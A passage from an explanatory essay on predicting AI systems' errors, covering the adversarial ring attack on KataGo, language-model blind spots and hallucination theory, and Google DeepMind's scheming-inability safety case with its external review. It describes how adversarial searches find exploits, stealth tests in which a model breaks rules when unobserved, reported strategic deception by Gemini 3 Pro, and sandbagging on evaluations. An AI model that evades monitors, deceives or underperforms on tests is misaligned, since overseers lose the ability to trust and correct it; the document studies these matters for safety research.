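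An informal trial in 2023, now mainly of historical interest, put Casper's dilemmas to GPT-4, then a leading language model. According to *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, the model gave the exploitable answer to most of them. But one failure took a handful of attempts to produce, and another came only after two correct answers, so GPT-4 did not make these errors consistently. It avoided some of the logical traps because it understood too little logic to fall into them. When a reader asked whether GPT-4 had really fallen for the dilemmas or had only written the most likely text, the post's writer agreed that it was probably better to think of the model as a predictor than as an agent.

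### How a search found KataGo's weakness

Programmers predicted the zugzwang error from the rule that causes it, and a philosopher can predict the two-box loss from the theory. Nobody had predicted KataGo's error this way. Wang and colleagues knew KataGo must have weak spots but not where they were, so they trained a second program to look for them.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. The search then explores how the game could continue after promising moves. Its size is measured in visits, the number of steps it adds to its tree of possible continuations before each move.

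Wang and colleagues could show the network any position and read its output, but they had no access to the weights inside it. They trained their adversary as follows:

1. The adversary started with random weights and played only against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning from its own moves and not from KataGo's.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict how KataGo would reply.
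3. Because a random player would lose nearly every game, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to one that searched more.

The search first found a trick that worked when KataGo played without look-ahead. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in force. It won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

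They repeated the search against the repaired program, and it found the attack that Pelrine later used. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly closes in. KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones but doesn't respond to the threat, and the adversary captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

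More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it didn't remove the weakness. The adversary, which used only 600 visits per move itself, had these results against the version without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

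KataGo's own forecasts directly test whether a capable agent can predict its errors. In the games it lost to the ring, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate fell only late, often just one move before the capture. Its forecasts were much more accurate in games against itself. KataGo judges Go positions better than any human on average, but an amateur who knows about the ring can judge positions that contain one better than KataGo.

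The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because wins by a stronger Go player would have shown that KataGo was imperfect, but not that it had a specific weakness. Researchers call a strategy optimised to exploit one opponent's failings an adversarial policy.

Training the ring attack took a lot of computation, equivalent to about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of what KataGo's training had taken. Other methods may need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a trained agent does badly, without training an opponent. It keeps a varied collection of these situations instead of only the worst.

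### From a program's discovery to a human strategy

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. The most likely explanation is that both programs share KataGo's weakness.

People could transfer the attack much better. Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used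 the attack against ELF OpenGo and three more programs.

The adversary did worse against Leela Zero because it predicted KataGo's replies, and Leela Zero often played differently. Pelrine understood the idea of the ring and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did. Finding the attack took access to the program and a lot of computing power, but using it required neither. An overseer might therefore be able to study one system and apply the lesson to another that it can't inspect. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could do the same, by developing an attack on a freely available system and then using it on a closed one.

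KataGo's error also shows that the definition of efficiency is ambiguous, because whether people can predict an agent's errors "in advance" depends on which tools they have and what others have already discovered. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. KataGo may have looked efficient for years relative to people without a search program. Once the search had found the ring, anyone who could follow the explanation could predict the error before a game began.

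### Three attempts to repair it

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The table gives the success of a new adversary against each defended program at 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a defended version from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues later beat the December 2023 version in the same way. After Wu added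 their new positions to the training, Tseng and colleagues produced the adversary in the table, which beat the May 2024 version with a larger, longer ring.

They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids.

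For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games. That adversary was trained with 26% as much computing as the defended KataGo. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made some attacks much harder.

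The third defence replaced the network because Wu had suggested that KataGo's type of network might learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, which would fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The project's website describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

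The failed repairs bear on the first premise of the self-correction argument. Wu knew about the bias and tried to correct it, but he succeeded only for the kinds of ring that he included in training. People see the later attacks as slight variations that are no harder to defend against, but the network's training on one kind of ring evidently doesn't carry over to the next. Describing the blind spot as "rings" is good enough for someone who wants to exploit it, but developers haven't managed to use that description to repair it completely.

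This doesn't prove a repair is impossible. Each defence increased the computing needed for a successful attack, and defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a faster way of finding varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents, or letting it keep learning while under attack.

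### Human players against Go programs in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game match (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin received two extra stones in the second game, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won that game with sound, ordinary play, settling much of the board early and protecting the lead. The match is not evidence about the ring attack.

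The same newspaper reports that an AI's reputation tends to make human players avoid fights with it. When it starts a fight or leaves one of its own groups undefended, they are almost sure that it has a good reply ready. Arbital advises ordinary players to respond the same way to a strange move by a chess program. This response is usually right, but it fails badly when KataGo neglects a ring, because the program has no reply and hasn't detected that it needs one. People who treat a capable system as efficient may overlook its errors.

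A month later Ke Jie, a Chinese player with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people could now beat even the best Go programs by pretending to play like an idiot. He said that people had learned the method from weak programs trained to beat strong ones, and that it could work even if the human gave the AI nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the news site 凤凰网. The method sounds like the adversarial policies described above. A remark on a livestream is weak evidence about the newest programs, but it suggests that leading players don't regard the problem as solved.

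Human novices can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. Unlike them and the agents in the self-correction argument, KataGo can't read an explanation and learns only from games. A more general agent could read Wang's paper, write a small program that counts the empty points around each group, and consult it before every move. The Go results show that a system can be far better than people at a task and still make errors that people can predict, but they leave open how long such errors would last in an agent that can understand a description of them.

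## Predicting where language models fail

Nobody predicted KataGo's weakness from its design, so it took a search program to find it. Language models' weaknesses may be easier to predict, because developers first train the models to predict the next word in text from the internet, and anyone can ask which tasks this prepares them for poorly.

### Predictions from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a language model would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should be irrelevant.

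Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability that a model gives to an output is proportional to

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

Only one message could have produced a given coded text in a cipher task. The probability of the coded text should therefore be zero under every other message, and how common each message is shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose a model gives the coded letters a probability of 0.9 under the right word and 0.1 under a similar wrong word. If both words are equally common, the right word gets 90%. If the wrong word is 100 times more common, the right word gets only 0.9 / (0.9 + 10), or about 8%. McCoy and colleagues expect models to behave as if they did this calculation, but don't claim that they actually do it.

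They tested the prediction with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make less probable versions, they replaced some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. A person who could decode the original sentences could also decode the shuffled ones, because the method works letter by letter.

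McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. People on internet forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in online text than a shift of 12. When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to doubt it. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

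The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extends the tests to five models and finds the predicted effects on many of the 11 tasks. The theory predicts which kinds of cases will be harder for a language model, but not whether the model will fail on them. GPT-4, for example, also got nearly half of the easier ciphers wrong. An overseer could use the theory to decide which cases to test first, but would still have to run the tests.

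### What newer models get right

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 answered at once, whereas reasoning models first write out a long series of intermediate steps. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 on shift ciphers, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

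The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. But it wrote far more intermediate text for the second task, and a gap in accuracy reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder. An overseer who looked only at accuracy on the original tasks would have concluded that the weakness was gone.

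McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run computer code. A short program can undo any shift cipher, however improbable the message, so this weakness should matter little to a current agent that writes and runs one. It could matter more when no simple program can solve the task. In *Rashid* (2026), a model had to decipher text with scrambled letters in an unidentified language. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. A preference for the most common language online fits McCoy's theory, but failure here is only weak evidence of a blind spot because the task is much harder than undoing a shift cipher. A 26-letter alphabet has 25 possible shifts and about 4 × 10^26 possible scrambles.

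Counting letters shows more clearly which failures have disappeared. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in four chunks, called tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. The letters are still available to the model, unlike the ice that the delivery robot's sensors couldn't detect. In McCoy's tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled at least 99.8% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved the problem by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

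By September 2026, the strongest models no longer needed to reason before answering to count letters correctly. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

Longer lists still cause failures. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a typical leading model counted up to 317 items almost perfectly, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. All 294 sets of measurements showed this sharp drop, but the limit depended on the model and the format. One leading model could count 89 copies of the letter *a* separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Among 77 models that can work with or without reasoning, the median change in the limit with reasoning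 was zero, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

This fits the definition of a blind spot well. Someone who has measured a model's limit can describe in advance the lists it will miscount, but must measure again for a different model or separator. A model that counts with a short program would avoid the problem.

Counting objects in pictures is harder to hand over to a program. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), the two strongest models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a limit of about 150 dots. Beyond their limits, all the models mostly undercounted. Anyone who knows this can predict that the true number is probably higher than the model's answer, so the models are not efficient relative to people on this task, in Arbital's sense. On photographs of 61 to 80 objects, even the strongest models gave the exact number only about 20% of the time.

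Researchers can also design questions to invite a particular wrong answer. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) takes 30 well-known riddles and removes the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the literal answer is right, but a model that relies on the familiar wording may still mention the horse.

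*DecoyCount* (2026) tests visual counting with decoys, which are wrong counts that a picture suggests. The six models tested included recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the six gave a decoy more often than the true count. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 43% correct, and a hint suited to the question raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points. With help, it could do a good part of the task it had failed, which suggests a blind spot and not just a hard set of pictures.

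### Why rare facts produce errors

Language models also make plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their theory explains why such errors would occur even if every statement in the training data were true.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 of them are of species that appear only once in the notebook. Alan Turing's estimator gives a chance of about 200 in 1,000, or 20%, that the next bird belongs to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthday doesn't appear in the data at all. No pattern connects people to their birthdays,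 so the model can only guess for these people, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The number of facts that appear once therefore measures how much is missing from the training data. The model may have memorised those facts perfectly, and its errors come from facts it never saw.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about base models, which have had only the first stage of training. With a probability of at least 99%,

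error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often they occur.

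For *s* = 20% and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. A well-designed learner can have an error rate close to 20%, so the guaranteed minimum could not be much higher.

The proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. If nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier is wrong about half the time, so nearly all the birthdays the model generates are false.

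Calibration matters because a model could avoid all errors by repeating only statements it has seen. But then it would give those statements too much probability and new ones too little, so it would predict text less well. Training for next-word prediction therefore discourages this. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

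An overseer can use this theory without access to the model, because facts with no pattern and few mentions are easy to describe in advance. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the training data, but they may get a date wrong if it appears only in one obituary.

Still, hallucination is avoidable in principle. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a stronger limit for an abstract program that sees examples from an unknown language and has to generate new ones. For any error rate, there is a collection of possible languages for which no program can achieve a lower rate, no matter how little of the language it covers. The theorem doesn't imply that English belongs to such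 a collection.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train a base model further before they release it, and could teach it to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

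They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model that is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 10% sure loses eight.

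This would help only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that it can. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answers were correct. If so, many confident errors come from what developers reward, and a change in grading could remove them without teaching the model any new facts. A model can also look up a date online, though none of the models in Kalai and colleagues' examples did.

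### Repeated errors and random errors

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time it was asked for a birthday, but a chess engine with plain null-move pruning makes the same mistake in zugzwang however often it searches the position. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model's error varies between attempts and how much is consistent.

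They split error into squared bias and variance, as statisticians do when they compare heuristics with regression. But instead of training a method on many samples, they took one trained model and asked it the same question many times, usually at least 30. The answers varied because the model chooses its words partly at random. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the worked examples that came before the question. Their main measure, error incoherence, is

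variance / (squared bias + variance).

The table uses the squared-error version of this for a question with four options. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on logarithms, but found similar results with both.

| How the model answers | Total error | Variance | Error incoherence | Majority of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 0% | wrong |
| Right 40%, one wrong option 60% | 1.20 | 0.48 | 40% | wrong |
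| Each option 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% | undecided |
| Right 70%, each wrong option 10% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 80% | right |

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, so only bias can be a blind spot. An overseer who has found a bias can expect it to return when the same kind of question comes up. When errors come from variance, the overseer can estimate how often runs will fail but can't predict which ones.

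If a model answered a birthday question by choosing uniformly from 365 dates, its error incoherence would be 50%, because its average answer would still be far from the truth. An overseer could predict that the model would get the birthday wrong, but not which date it would give.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models counted letters at close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Knowing these habits is enough to predict nearly all of the Gemma and Qwen models' errors, but it doesn't help predict any single Llama answer.

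### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems from real software projects, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. All these models are now well behind the best ones.

On every kind of task, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run to one question about disconnection.

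Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but had clearly higher error incoherence. This doesn't fully settle what causes the pattern, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one. The pattern would then come partly from the questions rather than from how the models reason.

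As Qwen3 models grew, their error incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Bias and variance both shrank, but on the hardest questions bias shrank faster. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error drops from 0.8 to 0.3 while error incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on hard questions as noisy.

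Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect of size in an artificial task. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

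As the theory predicts, averaging o4-mini's answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Bias didn't change. An agent acting in the world usually can't use this method, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, blind spots will account for a smaller share of errors on long tasks, and overseers will be able to anticipate fewer of them.

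### Objections to the measure

The forum user RobertM argued against this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Error incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost 100%, even though it is rarely wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would score 0%. RobertM also thought the results on model size were mixed at best. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions.

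A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more exactly. Anthropic now explains in its summary of the research that the measure concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur.

RobertM is right that the ratio can't show whether a very capable AI would pursue a harmful goal. The experiments are better evidence for the narrower claim that errors become less repeatable as tasks get longer. An overseer still has to worry about systematic failures, even if most failures are random.

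The ratio can easily hide blind spots. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model answers all of them as in the last row of the table. Its error incoherence is 80%. If it instead gives the same wrong answer to one question every time, the figure drops only to 77%. An overseer looking for blind spots should therefore measure bias separately for each question or group of questions.

### Predicting success from features of the task

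The theories so far cover a few kinds of failure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for a general method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

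A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%, as would predicting the model's average accuracy for every question, which is all an ordinary benchmark score allows.

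| Questions used for the test | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error in predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| Unseen tasks | 81% | 2 percentage points |
| Unseen benchmarks | 75% | 4 percentage points |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 79% on unseen ones. It also needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, while the predictor based on ratings needed four seconds on a laptop chip.

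People can predict a good deal about where a language model will fail, even on tasks the predictor has never seen, but the predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor ranks one pair in four the wrong way round, and its performance dropped most for reasoning models. The best model in the study, o1, got 84% of the questions right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few very difficult questions to challenge such models, and current models are much stronger.

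The predictor may also miss blind spots. It mainly learns that models fail when a question demands more than they can do, and many such questions are also hard for people. A blind spot is often a question that looks easy on every scale. For example, one of the leading models above correctly counts 50 letters separated by commas but not the same letters separated by section signs, though both lists demand the same knowledge and reasoning. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual a question is and might pick up the difference. If it doesn't, the predictor would give both lists the same chance of success, and an overseer would learn about the failure only by testing the model.

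## Oversight that relies on what an AI cannot do

If overseers can predict that an AI will fail at something, they may be able to use that failure as a safeguard. An inability argument is a case that an AI is safe because it lacks an ability it would need to cause harm. Overseers who can make this case don't have to show that the AI has no inclination to cause harm, which is harder. But the safeguard disappears if the AI acquires the ability, and developers work hard to make their AIs more capable.

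### From a harm to a missing ability

An inability argument has four steps:

1. Name the harm and the setting in which the AI could cause it.
2. Show that the AI could not cause this harm without certain abilities.
3. Test for those abilities and show that at least one is missing.
4. Leave a margin, so that the conclusion also covers the more capable models that will appear before the next tests.

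Google DeepMind published such an argument in 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend, and assumes that the model works inside the company. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company considered three ways such a model could cause severe harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, and concluded that all three require the same two abilities.

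One capability is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, how it is trained and what circumstances it is in. The model would need only a basic level of this. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. The model would have to match the most skilled humans at stealth, because Phuong and colleagues assume that a company's ordinary oversight already stops anyone less skilled from doing severe damage.

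If severe harm requires both abilities, the overseer only has to show that the model lacks one of them. A model that fully understands its situation but always gets caught would be safe, and so would one that is very good at hiding its actions but doesn't know it has an overseer.

### Tests of stealth and situational awareness

Phuong and colleagues designed eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In "Max Tokens", a test of awareness, the settings of the program that runs the model severely limit how much it can write at a time, and the task requires a longer text. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the settings. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", a test of stealth, the model answers customer support requests and can work faster by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores best if it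 works out when it can break a rule without being caught. The model has instructions to pursue the goal, so the tests measure its ability to do these things and give little evidence of whether it is inclined to.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google DeepMind scored, broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published three months later, reports little change in stealth but a jump in awareness. The new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. Its results on the other tests were inconsistent, and the company judged it still below the level that would call for a closer look. Both models are now old, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

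Google DeepMind has relied on these results. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

How much a failed test proves depends partly on the number of attempts. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test. A model that fails all 50 could still have a success rate of about 6%, since a model with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about 5% of the time. If the overseer catches the model's first failed attempt in real use and withdraws it, the risk at that rate is only the 6% chance that the first attempt succeeds. If failed attempts go unnoticed, the model can try again, and 20 attempts would give it a 71% chance of at least one success.

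### Objections from outside reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's case, and in April 2026 they published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the company for making the argument and the tests public, but disputed the second and third steps.

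The reviewers argue that a model may not need situational awareness if the people who deploy it supply the same information. The model can learn where it is and what it has access to from instructions, stored notes from earlier sessions and internal documents. An employee may also grant it far more access than the task requires. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding assistant changes the configuration of a cloud service, a colleague approves the change, and the service later collapses under ordinary load. The assistant needs neither situational awareness nor stealth to cause this. Such an accident isn't scheming, so it doesn't undermine the narrower argument. But the safety case's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers accidents too.

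A model may not need stealth if it has some other superhuman ability. If it writes code that no reviewer can understand, or acts before anyone can respond, it doesn't have to hide. It might also produce so much work that people can check only a fraction of it. Phuong and colleagues listed several of these possibilities themselves, but Barrett and colleagues object that Phuong's team neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

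The reviewers' third objection is that the case assumes oversight is effective without showing that it is. The company's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting this. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

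The second example is weaker because the reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both examples were also accidents, and a saboteur would have had to find such a change deliberately. Still, if ordinary checks missed a disastrous mistake, they could also miss sabotage that looks like a mistake. The CrowdStrike case alone refutes the claim that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled from causing severe harm.

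Barrett and colleagues point out that nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the model realising that it has to edit a settings file. That makes about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or handles software badly, even if it understands its situation. The reviewers concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do what the tests required, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

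The safety case's reasoning is also circular, because a model aware enough to recognise a test could deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score then means either that the model lacks awareness or that it has enough to hide it, and the safety case included nothing to rule out the second.

The reviewers applied the standards of industries such as aviation, where engineers may have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, at the 95% confidence used above, would take about three billion trials without a failure, far more than any set of AI tests includes. But the reviewers couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had relied on the case when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research. They also described the case's gaps as typical of the field.

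### The margin for future models

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous, and calls the margin between them a safety buffer. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of testing will reach the dangerous level.

This works only if abilities improve slowly enough between rounds. According to Barrett and colleagues, the 2025 safety case was meant to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro came three months apart, and in that time three of the eleven awareness tests went from never consistently solved to almost always solved. Some of the gain may have come from testing the newer model in a mode that uses more computation, but users can switch that mode on, so an overseer has to allow for it too.

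The reviewers add that developers have commercial reasons to close this gap. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning, creativity and an understanding of what others believe, all of which customers want. A chess programmer can leave the zugzwang error alone because fixing it gains almost nothing, but a company that sells agents has no such reason to leave its models unaware of their surroundings.

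Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes what the company will do once a model has enough awareness and stealth that it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company will periodically assess the remaining risk, taking into account the model's inclinations and the defences around it. If the risk from internal use is too high, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring what the model writes while it reasons. Developers can therefore argue that a model is safe because it is unable to undermine control only while they can rule out that ability, and after that they need other arguments.

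An overseer can also use several arguments at once. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and, separately, that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. It adds that Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the models' full ability to deceive.

### Limited control over written reasoning

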